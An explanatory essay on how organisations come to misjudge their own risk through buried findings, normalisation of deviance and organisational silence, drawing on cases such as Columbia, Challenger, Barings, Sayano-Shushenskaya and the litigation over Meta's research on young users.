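# How organisations lose the ability to know their own risk: buried findings and risk estimates that part from reality

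## What it means for an organisation to know its own risk

An organisation that runs something dangerous, such as a railway, a reactor or a bank's trading desk, cannot observe its risk directly. Serious accidents are too rare for yearly counts to measure the risk, so the people in charge judge it from inspections, test results, small incidents, complaints and engineers' opinions. Senior people rarely see this evidence first-hand and rely on what their subordinates write about it. Since the 1970s, sociologists and safety researchers have studied how this way of judging risk fails, and why inquiries into large accidents so often find that someone inside the organisation knew of the danger but the people with the power to act did not.

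A simple explanation for why organisations misjudge their own risk is that people hide bad news. In a stronger version, each concealment makes the next one easier, until leaders can no longer tell how exposed the organisation is. Other researchers think hiding has little to do with it. The dispute now extends to companies that develop artificial intelligence. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that these companies may drift towards failure much as NASA and Boeing did, and without negligence or malice.

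### Some terms, and a bus company

Take a company that runs 40 school buses. Its mechanics inspect the fleet and discover corroded brake lines on six buses. Each result is a *finding*, which is a test result, incident, analysis or warning that bears on how dangerous an activity is. The depot manager, who would have to cancel routes, passes two of the findings to the owner and withholds the other four. The owner repairs two buses and considers the fleet sound. The manager's act is *suppression*, which means knowingly keeping a finding from the record or from the people who decide. Cancelling the inspections to avoid findings would also be suppression.

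That belief, along with the maintenance reports and anything else the owner relies on, is the company's *internal risk model*. It can be as simple as a shared conviction that the brakes are fine, with no numbers. The *actual exposure* is the real chance and size of the harm, which here comes from four buses still carrying children on corroded brake lines. *Divergence* is the gap between the internal risk model and the actual exposure.

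The owner received two of the six findings, so the *reporting rate* is one third. An owner who knew that rate could multiply the number of reported findings by three to get the true total, but this owner has no way of knowing it. Suppose six more lines corrode the following year and the manager reports only one. The owner sees reported faults fall from two to one and concludes that maintenance is improving. The reports would look the same if the mechanics had halved the number of faults and the manager had still reported a third of them.

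### How a finding travels, and where it stops

In a large organisation, more people handle a finding. An engineer notices something and writes it down. A supervisor decides whether it is worth raising. If it is, somebody condenses it into a summary with dozens of other items, reviewers mark it "open" or "accepted" at a meeting, and executives may see a line about it on a slide. Most of this shortening is necessary, since nobody at head office can read every log, but it tends to remove expressions of doubt along with the detail.

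The last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return in 2003, is an example. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, describe how a team of engineers assessed the damage after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing during launch. Their modelling tool indicated a dangerous amount of damage. They believed that the tool tended to overestimate damage, so they judged the damage acceptable, though without great confidence. As the result was passed up to the mission's managers, less of this uncertainty was reported, and the managers took the analysis as confirmation that the strike did not matter.

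Warnings also stop for other reasons, which *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) sorts by what happens to the warning. Sometimes nobody recognises the warning, because it fits no existing belief. Enron's board received substantial information about the energy company's practice of moving assets off the balance sheet, but had come to see this as a necessary part of the business. Sometimes people formally register a warning and then discount it. At Barings, a London merchant bank, internal auditors objected in mid-1994 that Nick Leeson ran both the trading and the back office in Singapore. The head of the investment banking group, the finance director and the chief operating officer all saw the report, but nobody had separated the two jobs by February 1995, when Leeson's losses of about $1 billion bankrupted the bank. Sometimes people understand the warning, but the organisation's rules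 block a response. Engineers and contractors asked three times for better images of Columbia's wing, and managers cancelled all three requests, partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels.

Barings deserves particular notice, because there the finding arrived. A reporting rate of 100% does not guarantee that anybody changes their mind.

Choo's categories leave little room for people who keep quiet, though there is good evidence that such people exist. Chernov (2015), in *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission*, describes a private conversation with a senior manager of RusHydro, Russia's largest power-generating company. The manager said that station managers preferred to send reassuring reports, so head office had told its security service to gather separate information on the condition of more than 50 hydropower stations.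 More than a year later, in August 2009, the rotor of a turbine at the company's Sayano-Shushenskaya station shot out, flooded the turbine hall and killed 75 workers. The station's managers had known of abnormal vibrations in that turbine for months and had not warned head office. The security service had missed them too, so head office could not tell which station was in trouble, even though it knew its reports were too reassuring.

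*Averting Disaster Before It Strikes*, a handbook by Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues based on interviews with 100 executives at 65 infrastructure companies, describes a common pattern in major industrial disasters, in which workers knew about the risk but nobody dared to tell the people who could have acted. Part of the reason lies with senior managers, who must spend money once they hear of a critical risk and then explain to shareholders why profits will fall short.

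### Deceiving others and losing the truth

The term "cover-up" is used for two conditions that are easily confused. In the first, a company deceives its regulator but keeps an accurate private record, so it knows how dangerous it is. Its conduct may be disgraceful, but it can still quietly fix the problem or stop in time. In the second, the company is left with only the flattering record, and its leaders believe it. Threatening them with penalties for lying will do little good because they think they are telling the truth.

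A company that deceives others about its risk can stop deceiving anyone and become ignorant of the risk itself, without anybody deciding that it should. The depot manager in the earlier example knows about the four buses. When the manager retires, the successor opens a file that lists two faults, both repaired. A consultant calculates the fleet's failure rate from the same file. The owner, who once approved a reassuring letter to the school authorities, bases the next year's maintenance budget on that letter.

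Real cases usually show only parts of this process. At Chernobyl, in Chernov's account, the reactor's developers kept its design defects secret from the Soviet leadership and concealed minor accidents at some plants from the operators of others. In 1986 the operators, unaware of the defects, ran a test under extreme conditions in which those defects became decisive. The Sayano-Shushenskaya accident had a similar but longer history. Vibration had worn out the bolts on a turbine cap, as it had in a smaller accident in 1983 at Nurek, in Soviet Tajikistan. The ministry did not circulate news of the Nurek accident widely, and for the next 25 years engineers ran similar turbines without ultrasound tests and regarded minor vibration as normal.

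Gaps in records can mislead analysts as easily as engineers. Before Columbia's last flight, a NASA report put the chance of losing no foam from the relevant area at 99%. Rae and Alexander point out that the calculation left out several known losses and treated flights with no record of foam loss as flights that had lost none. Accident investigators later put the chance of a loss at about 10%, ten times the 1% implied by the report. An accidental gap in the records can distort a calculation like this as much as a deliberate one.

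The best-known example of leaders coming to believe their own publicity is the evacuation plan that the Long Island Lighting Company drew up for its Shoreham nuclear power station. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review of accident theories by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, summarises a 1996 study of the plan by the sociologists Lee Clarke and Charles Perrow. Planners write such documents to persuade regulators and opponents, so they make optimistic assumptions about roads, weather and people. Clarke and Perrow called the results "fantasy documents" and argued that organisations come to believe in them despite contrary experience. The company judged its largest rehearsal a success, but a panel of three judges doubted the quality of the preparations, as did Clarke and Perrow. This is decent evidence that a company can rate its own plan too generously. It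 is weaker evidence that deceit turned into ignorance, because that would require managers to have once known better and then forgotten.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the view that burying findings destroys an organisation's knowledge of its own risk runs as follows.

1. People in the organisation bury some findings.
2. Burying one finding raises the chance that they will bury the next.
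3. The organisation builds its internal risk model from the findings that remain.
4. Confidence therefore rises, while actual exposure does not fall.
5. When failure comes, it surprises the people in charge.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that burying findings leads to more burying. An experienced director might learn to discount a steady bias, as the bus owner could by multiplying by three, but if the claim is true, the bias grows and last year's correction is wrong this year.

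Missing findings also raise confidence only if leaders treat silence as good news. A director who is alarmed by the absence of reports and sends somebody to look prevents this. So does an *independent channel*, a route by which findings reach decision-makers or outsiders without passing through the managers they may embarrass. RusHydro's security service was an attempt at one.

On 4 January 2000 two trains collided at Åsta, on the Røros line in Norway. The line lacked automatic train control, which would probably have stopped one of the trains inside the station area. State railway policy had required the system by 1995 on every line with remotely controlled signals, but from 1993 managers kept moving the money elsewhere. According to SINTEF, the traffic safety manager raised the matter at two top management meetings in 1995, with the managing director present, then wrote a memo in 1996 and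 another in 1997. The managing director later told the inquiry that he could not remember receiving one of the memos and that he had believed the line was safe.

Nobody in this account hides anything. The safety manager ranked lower than his predecessor and had more trouble getting attention. Top management saw that fatal accidents had been falling for years, with exceptionally good figures in 1996 and 1997. It concluded that safety was under control and turned to punctuality and new services. The figures were real, but they contained no information about what would happen when two trains met on a line without the missing equipment.

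### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner gave the first general account of disasters that follow years of misread signs. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the public inquiries into three British disasters, and the book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) extended the work to 84 official accident reports published over eleven years. Turner called the period in which contrary signs accumulate, unnoticed or misread, the *incubation period*. It is the second of six stages:

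- a notionally normal starting point, at which people's beliefs about hazards are accurate enough to get by and their precautions match those beliefs;
- the incubation period;
- a precipitating event, which exposes the beliefs as wrong;
- the onset, when the harm itself follows;
- rescue and salvage, with hurried first changes of mind;
- full cultural readjustment, usually through an inquiry, after which people adopt new beliefs and new precautions.

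Aberfan, one of the three disasters in the 1976 article, shows how long the second stage can last. In October 1966 a tip of colliery waste slid down a Welsh mountainside onto a village school and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Those responsible for the mine shared a belief that tips were harmless and that the dangers of mining lay elsewhere. Yet according to Jay's *A Nation of Telepaths*, the inquiry heard that an engineering report of 1939 had described sliding tips as a serious risk across the Welsh valleys, a nearby tip had slid 1,800 feet in 1944, and the tip that later buried the school had partly collapsed in 1963.

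*Barry Turner*, a retrospective, sets out four reasons Turner gave for why nobody put the information together. Rigid beliefs make people overlook events, dismiss outsiders' complaints or fix on a lesser problem, a "decoy", that draws attention from the larger one. In complicated situations, information is scattered among people who never combine it. Precautions go out of date, so nobody remarks on violations. And people are reluctant to fear the worst. Turner did not list deliberate concealment, though he came near to it when he added that powerful groups get to define what counts as a hazard. Most of the people in these cases are mistaken rather than dishonest.

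Turner's definition of a disaster includes surprise, because it requires "the collapse of precautions which had hitherto been culturally accepted as adequate". A gamble that everybody understood and that went badly would not qualify. The model is therefore weaker evidence that disasters surprise people, since it selects the cases in which they do. SINTEF stresses a more useful result, which is that somebody is nearly always aware of the danger during incubation. If that is right, collecting more data will not help much, and what matters is who hears about the danger and how they interpret it.

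### Four explanations and a doubt

Turner's model does not settle what most prevents the knowledge from spreading. Chernov found more than 30 recurring causes of failed communication across 45 disasters and largely blames suppression, though some of the distortion was unintended. A second school emphasises *normalisation of deviance*, in which people openly come to accept a danger sign because earlier instances did no harm. In *collective denial*, members of a group each discount bad news partly because the others do. A researcher interviewed in HEC Stories' *Why Do Companies Ignore the Signs of an Impending Crisis?* found that many Irish bank executives "knew" before 2008 that something was coming and did nothing. Rae and Alexander blame the safety work itself, which can raise confidence more than its knowledge of real problems warrants. They call this *probative blindness*.

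Sceptics reply that all of this may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious once it has happened. Perrow complained that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and never similar ones that did not. Even *The hazard of concealing risk*, a favourable review of Chernov and Didier Sornette's book on these cases, concedes that plenty of concealment probably goes unseen because no disaster follows.

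Documents from before an accident can help to distinguish between the explanations. If people suppressed a finding, the documents should contain either a private account that is worse than the official one or an instruction to drop a test. If people normalised a danger, there should be a single account that openly records the danger sign, and the written reasons for accepting it should grow looser over the years. Executives in denial have the report but do not open it, and they keep their own savings in the company, which would be foolish if they privately knew the truth. Investigators can detect uninformative safety work by planting a known fault and checking whether the inspectors find it. To assess the sceptics' doubt, they would need to know how often findings disappear in organisations that never have an accident.

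Conduct alone does not show what a manager believed about a risk. Rae and Alexander acknowledge that a manager acting sensibly on a false belief can do exactly the same thing as one acting recklessly on a true belief. Their method therefore assumes that people acted reasonably on what they believed, which is a fair way to look for honest error but a poor way to look for concealment. That assumption can change how we interpret the Sayano-Shushenskaya case. Chernov reports that engineers had long regarded minor vibrations as normal, and that the station's managers kept quiet for months about abnormal ones. Whether that silence was suppression or normalisation depends on what the managers thought the vibration meant.

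## The view that each buried finding makes the next easier to bury

Directors can learn to correct for a steady bias, so the argument that concealment ends in ignorance holds only if burying one finding makes burying the next more likely. This could happen in at least five ways, which involve different people and leave different traces, so an organisation may have one without the others.

### Precedent

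Suppose the depot manager at the bus company has always kept a bus off the road if its brake lines show any corrosion. One Friday there is no spare bus, so the manager sends out a slightly corroded one and leaves the fault off the report. Nothing happens. The next bus has slightly worse corrosion. It fails the old rule, but the manager compares it with Friday's bus, sees little difference and passes it. The standard for the third case then drops again. A supervisor who wants to hold a bus back will now also be asked why it is different from the two that went out.

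Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tried to produce this kind of slide in the laboratory by paying 76 people, mostly students, to act as auditors. Each saw 16 photographs of jars holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the jar's value, and could sign a statement that the estimate was within 10% of the truth. Signing earned 4% of the estimate, so inflated estimates paid more. There was a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 fine for signing a bad estimate. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. Both groups judged identical estimates in the last six rounds. Those who had seen the gradual rise signed 52% of them, and the others signed 24%.

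In a second experiment, 74 new participants went through 12 such rounds and then estimated the amount of money themselves, with a reward for accuracy. Those who had seen the slow rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the other group. The slow rise had apparently shifted what they believed, though their average guess was still well below $14.

These results should now carry little weight. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote, on Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* page, that a direct replication of a representative study from the paper did not confirm the original result. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, no longer stands by the paper's claims and reports never having had the raw data. Even a successful replication would have only partly supported this view, because if a slow rise changes what people believe, they are making an honest mistake when they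 sign, which is closer to normalisation of deviance than to suppression.

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, studied people's own cheating instead. Participants solved problems over three rounds, with higher pay per problem each round, and could lie about how many they had solved. In the researchers' summary, quoted by Big Think, half the participants cheated in the first round for 25 cents a problem, and 60% cheated in the last for $2.50. In a comparison group with no chance to cheat in the first two rounds, only about 30% cheated in the last. Snyder and Christian, two members of the team, attribute the difference to rationalisation. In UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope*, they describe people who tell themselves that nobody got hurt and then feel free to do something slightly worse. Another possible explanation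 is that the first group had two rounds to learn that nobody was checking. The difference may not matter much for an organisation, since people also learn from a precedent what they can get away with.

Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, found a steadier increase in dishonesty. In their experiment, 80 volunteers advised an unseen partner on how much money a jar of pennies held. When volunteers could profit by exaggerating at the partner's expense, their exaggerations started small and grew over the session. Brain scans of some volunteers showed a weakening response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Larger drops in this response from one decision to the next predicted larger increases in dishonesty afterwards.

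These volunteers were in a very different position from people in an organisation. They acted alone, for a short time, and kept the money, while a depot manager has colleagues, a file of past cases and a career to think about. A manager whose discomfort at lying has faded does not pass that on to a successor, and a second person who checks each decision can stop a slide into dishonesty that the manager has not noticed. But an organisation's standards can also slip without anyone in it becoming more dishonest, if each new employee copies the last case that got through. Experiments on individuals cannot measure how often that happens.

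Company accounts are a closer comparison. *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (Schrand and Zechman, 2012) examined 49 companies that had faced action from the US Securities and Exchange Commission over misstated accounts. In about a quarter of them, the misstatement met the legal standard for intent. In the rest, the first misstatement looked like optimism that may have been sincere. When the hoped-for profits did not arrive, executives had to either admit the error or misstate the figures on purpose, and the misstatements grew.

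This is decent evidence that small misreporting can turn into large misreporting in real companies. It does not show how often this happens, because an optimistic executive whose sales came through the next quarter would never have attracted the regulator's attention. Also, reporting next year's profit early leaves next year's accounts short, and safety findings mostly lack this kind of link. Hiding one corroded brake line, for example, does not cause another to corrode.

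### Liability

Hiding one fault can make the next riskier to report. Reporting the first corroded line in the spring would have meant cancelling a route, so the depot manager hid it. If the manager reports a similar fault in the autumn, the owner will want to know whether anybody has seen it before. An inspection of the whole fleet may then uncover the spring fault and the date on which the manager learned of it. The manager could now lose a job as well as a route. A manager who would have reported the autumn fault if it had come first may therefore hide it, and would then have two faults to keep hidden.

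Liability could make successive findings easier to bury even if nobody feels less guilty or changes their mind about what is safe. If liability is the cause, we would expect people to be most secretive about findings that resemble earlier ones, and to worry a good deal about dates, drafts and who received which copy.

The pressure to keep burying findings affects only those who would be blamed for the earlier ones. A new depot manager can report old faults, leave the predecessor to take the blame, and perhaps even gain by it. But the company remains legally liable after its managers leave, so its lawyers may keep protecting a concealment that none of the present managers chose.

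### Silence and departure

Findings depend on people being willing to look for trouble and mention it. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) proposed a model of how a whole workforce can stop doing so. The process starts with managers who dislike bad news about their own decisions, especially from subordinates. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter version of the argument, such managers also tend to assume that employees are self-interested, management knows best and agreement is healthy. They ask for few opinions and show annoyance at unwelcome ones.

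Employees then discuss with each other whether it is safe to speak up. Much of what they know is second-hand, so they often exaggerate the danger. If somebody objects at a meeting and later misses a promotion, the story that objectors get punished may spread whether or not the objection was the reason. People stop raising problems, and managers take the silence for agreement and success. Employees who feel shut out also become less committed, which appears to confirm the managers' low opinion of them.

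One buried report can make later findings easier to bury, because its author knows it was buried and will probably tell friends. The next time, several people may decide not to write anything. Some of them leave, and Morrison and Milliken list staff turnover among the effects of enforced silence. Those who mind buried findings least are the most likely to stay. Managers then no longer need to suppress findings, because staff have stopped reporting them.

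Plenty of evidence shows that silence is common. In Morrison and Milliken's interviews with working MBA students, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. A 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, summarised in Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, gives the same figure for 40 full-time employees. But silence this common must also occur in a great many organisations that never have a disaster, and a single round of interviews cannot show whether one silence leads to another.

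### Lost measurement

Somebody who hides a result has to worry about the people who produced it and the copies they kept, so it is safer not to obtain the result. In a typical case, a study might find something unwelcome. A manager cancels the follow-up, citing the cost or a weakness in the method, and the team moves to other work. Regular data collection stops, so nobody has a baseline for noticing a change. A year later another employee suspects the same problem and asks for money to investigate. The manager asks for evidence, but there is none because of the earlier cancellation.

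This kind of loss is hard to see from reporting rates, because an organisation that has stopped looking for problems has few findings and may report all of them.

### A contaminated record

After the first act of concealment, the record can keep misleading honest people, like the consultant who worked from the retired depot manager's file. If a second analyst cites the consultant's failure rate, the company has two documents that appear to support each other, although both depend on the same file. When a mechanic brings in a badly corroded line, the result conflicts with years of apparently good evidence. The supervisor reasonably suspects the mechanic or the gauge, dismisses the finding and enters another clean inspection.

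That supervisor has made an honest mistake. An investigator who arrived late and interviewed no one else would conclude that nobody had hidden anything.

### How far one burial can spread

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, helps to pin down the word "cumulative". Let *m* be the average number of further burials that each burial causes. One burial leads to *m* more, which lead to *m*² more, and so on. The total, including the first, is

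1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*), if *m* is below 1.

At *m* = 0.5 one burial leads on average to 2 in total, and at *m* = 0.9 to 10. At *m* = 1 or more the expected total grows without limit, though in practice it stops growing when there is nothing left to bury. Even when *m* is above 1, a particular chain may end at once because the second person refuses to go along.

Suppose a company produces 100 findings a year, and its managers bury 8 of them for reasons unconnected with any earlier burial, such as a tight budget. If each burial leads to an average of *m* = 0.5 further burials, the yearly total settles at 16, so 84% of findings get through. At *m* = 0.9 it settles at 80, and only 20% get through. The company is then in a terrible state, but its bias is still steady. For leaders' picture of the risk to keep getting worse, *m* must be 1 or more for at least some time, which is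 a much stronger claim than that burials encourage one another. Estimating *m* would require a dated list of buried findings with the reason for each, and few organisations are likely to keep one.

When *m* is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the total. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total, from 10 to 5. An independent channel would lower *m*, since a manager gains little by hiding a fault that the owner will hear about anyway. Keeping the original inspection sheets would also lower it, because a later analyst could go back to them. Punishing old concealments without leniency for people who confess would probably raise *m*, as would letting one office decide both which studies go ahead and who reads them.

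Replacing the people at the top could help or hurt. Morrison and Milliken recommend it for breaking an established silence, because managers who have long worked together stop questioning their assumptions, but they also warn that outsiders may be more distant from the workforce. New managers have no concealments of their own to protect, but they have to rely on records that leave out the buried findings.

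Each buried finding also adds to the number of people who know something damaging, so a long series of them ought to become harder to keep secret. After a leak, the company may decide that concealment does not work, or it may decide that its researchers should write less down.

### Meta's research on young users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and makes virtual-reality headsets, had to respond to such a leak in 2021. Public accounts of how it handles research come largely from opponents in court and former employees, and Meta disputes most of what they say.

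The earliest episode is Project Mercury, a 2020 study that Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen on what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) describes a filing by US school districts that are suing the company. According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company, and that staff privately assured Nick Clegg, then head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. One employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, says the company stopped the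 study because its method was flawed.

The complaint about method could be sincere, since people who have read that Facebook makes its users unhappy may report feeling better after quitting because they expect to. But that is a reason to run a better study, which Meta allegedly chose not to do. If the districts are right about Clegg, at least one senior executive knew of the finding and had been assured that it was sound. Meta would then have known more about its risk than the public did, so it would have been deceiving others but would not yet have lost sight of the risk itself.

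In 2021 a *Wall Street Journal* series based on documents from Frances Haugen, a Facebook whistleblower, reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta then changed its rules for research. Two former researchers on its virtual-reality products, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, described the effects of the change to the US Senate Judiciary Committee at a 2025 hearing on whether Meta had buried child-safety research.

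In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn says that lawyers reviewed sensitive research at every stage. They ruled out some studies because having the knowledge would be "risky" for Meta, and they had others changed to collect less incriminating data. They also decided who could read the results, and they edited nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. Researchers who objected were told that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes" for themselves.

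*Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* gives a similar account. Savage, the only researcher on the virtual-reality team assigned to young users, says lawyers would not allow an investigation into what kinds of harm children were experiencing, so Savage collected what evidence there was from public app reviews. Project Horton, a study of how to establish users' ages, received formal approval, but Meta never ran it.

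Meta denies nearly all of this. It told *The Washington Post* that lawyers give advice and never edit research results, that research leaders decide which studies go ahead, and that the researchers' examples were "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said the changes after 2021 were meant to keep research accurate and of high quality, and that research leaders dropped Project Horton because other age and parental-control tools were already in development. It also pointed to almost 180 approved studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, though that figure does not show whether lawyers removed anything from them. Savage replies that approval does not mean a study took place, and Sattizahn says the six whistleblowers did many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they describe.

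Evidence on that point emerged in August 2026, when several states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. MLex (2026) reported on a July 2023 internal chat among members of Instagram's well-being team as they watched at least six company lawyers edit slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and another executive. The lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times. They also changed a statement that teenagers and parents "are worried about" social media to say they "care deeply" about it. One team member guessed that the lawyers did not want a paper trail to leaders who might have to testify. Another wrote that the purpose was "to avoid more facebook files", the name of the *Journal*'s 2021 series.

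Here, unlike in 2020, information was allegedly being removed before it reached executives. Mosseri testified that the chat was "all news to me", denied ever encouraging people to bring less information, and said that legal review was meant to give executives the best information possible. Francesco Fogu, the director of product design who took part in the chat, agreed that the lawyers had made significant changes. But he also testified that the team made sure anything cut from the beginning of the presentation appeared later in it, and that the meeting led to Instagram's protected accounts for teenagers in 2024. If that is accurate, Mosseri may have seen the figures. The chat is good evidence that lawyers tried to limit what executives saw, but Fogu's testimony makes it less clear that they succeeded.

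Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told the Oakland jury that Instagram's attitude to users under 13 was "don't ask, don't tell", and that it had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of suspected children. Meta rejects the states' claims (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). Béjar last worked for the company in 2021, so his testimony does not show whether matters worsened after the leak.

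If the researchers' accounts are right, liability and lost measurement both played a part at Meta. It is much less clear that one burial led to the next. Sattizahn and Savage say the heavy legal control began in 2021, after the public had read employees' frank research. The company seems to have learned that candid documents were dangerous, not that concealment was easy. By July 2023 the states' investigation was also well advanced. In the illustration's terms, the threat of lawsuits could have raised the number of fresh burials each year while *m* stayed at zero. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know how many studies lawyers blocked or edited each year, and whether that number kept rising when the legal threat did not.

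### What the courts have decided

Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury decided that the company had broken the state's consumer-protection law, on accusations that it hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about harm to children's mental health. The penalty was $375 million for thousands of violations (Lee, *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, 2026). Meta's lawyers had argued that the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful content. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that harmed a young user and awarded $6 million (NYU CCS, *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and ABC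 News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July.

The New Mexico verdict supports the claim that Meta misled the public. If anything, it counts against the claim that Meta lost sight of its own risk, because a company has to know about a risk to hide it.

On 26 August, the day after the chat came out in court, the states announced a settlement that ended the Oakland trial before a jury ruled on the edited slides. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) put the settlement at up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, with more than $1 billion for Texas in a separate agreement. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed the judge's approval. Hall's *Internal Meta documents were at the center* (2026) reports that Tennessee's separate case,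 in which a former researcher had accused Meta of suppressing findings, also ended in a settlement.

Under the terms JURIST describes, an independent auditor would have access to Meta's relevant data, records and staff, but not to material covered by legal privilege. The auditor would report to a committee of state attorneys general, and most obligations would last ten years. Privilege had kept the states from obtaining parts of the 2023 chat until the judge ruled, midway through the trial, that the lawyers had been giving business advice.

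## Nobody hid anything: gradual acceptance of danger signs at NASA

Lawyers at Meta are accused of cutting figures from reports before executives saw them. The engineers who worked on the boosters of NASA's space shuttle Challenger mostly shared what they found. For years they measured and recorded damage to a critical seal and discussed it with their managers, and both groups agreed that the shuttle was safe to fly. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

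The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case that year because it looked like misconduct. A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former attorney general, had described managers who broke rules to keep to a launch schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that in the thirteenth month of her research she examined the three most controversial alleged violations and found that all of them had followed NASA's rules. For example, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had "waived" a restriction called a launch constraint before six flights in a row, and the commission took this to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review. Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on an archive of more than 122,000 pages, concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake,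 not misconduct.

### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between segments, and putty shielded them from the heat. The first ring had to hold back the gas, and the second was a backup. A similar pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. The designers expected hot gas would never touch the rings. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters, and the contractor Morton Thiokol built them in Utah.

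The first bad sign came before any shuttle had flown. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Thiokol tested the strength of a booster case in 1977 by filling it with pressurised water. The metal parts of the joint bent apart, which loosened their grip on the rings. Thiokol doubted that this would cause much trouble, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that October that the option of "no change" to the design was unacceptable, and listed possible fixes. NASA and Thiokol settled on larger rings and a tighter fit.

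After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers concluded that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part that had no dependable backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983, days before the next flight.

### The five-step cycle

Vaughan found that engineers and managers repeatedly went through the same sequence. The clearest example followed the shuttle's tenth flight, in February 1984.

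1. *Sign of danger.* Engineers found that hot gas had eaten about 0.04 inches into the first ring of two joints.
2. *Official acknowledgement.* Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall entered the damage in its tracking system.
3. *Review.* Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at three times the motor's pressure.
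4. *Official acceptance.* In late March, headquarters approved the next flight and accepted that some erosion was possible.
5. *Launch.* The shuttle flew on 6 April, and the deepest erosion was 0.034 inches.

The calculation was real engineering, although its margin was only about 5%, but it changed the standard that reviewers applied. At first, the standard was that gas should not reach the rings at all. Reviewers now asked whether the damage was less than 0.090 inches, and each flight that stayed below this seemed to confirm the limit. An appendix by the Rogers Commission traces what reviewers accepted after each of the main danger signs.

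| Flight | Sign of danger | What reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Erosion of 0.053 inches in a first ring | No discussion at the next readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion of about 0.04 inches in two joints | "Acceptable" erosion, up to 0.090 inches |
| August 1984 | Erosion in two joints, and the first soot past a first ring | "Allowable" erosion |
| January 1985 | Soot past the first ring in four joints, and heat on a backup ring | An "acceptable risk" |
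| April 1985 | A first ring that never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and a backup ring that lost 0.032 | Erosion of the backup ring, given a stronger leak test |
| October 1985 | Erosion of 0.075 inches, and soot past the first ring in two other joints | Damage "within previously accepted experience" |

Reviewers openly relied on earlier decisions. In February 1985 the chart for headquarters cited the March 1984 review as the reason for accepting the latest damage. The April 1985 flight should have ended this reliance, because the ring lost more than twice Thiokol's predicted maximum at the time, 0.070 inches. Mulloy argued that the ring had never seated properly and that the prediction applied only to rings that sealed. He thought the leak test before launch had used too little pressure, so putty had hidden the fault. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked him why the same failure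 had not cast doubt on the analysis for the joints between segments. He replied that those joints were already tested at the higher pressure.

NASA and Thiokol both knew that the stronger test blew holes in the putty through which gas could reach the rings. The share of flights with damage at the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% after NASA doubled the test pressure in 1983, and to 88% after it doubled the pressure again in 1985.

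By the autumn of 1985 reviewers had largely stopped giving a limit for erosion. They described new erosion as "within experience base", and in December they told headquarters that a flight with erosion in both nozzle joints had produced no anomalies. Normalisation should produce a record like this one, kept in the open but with increasingly loose reasons for accepting the erosion.

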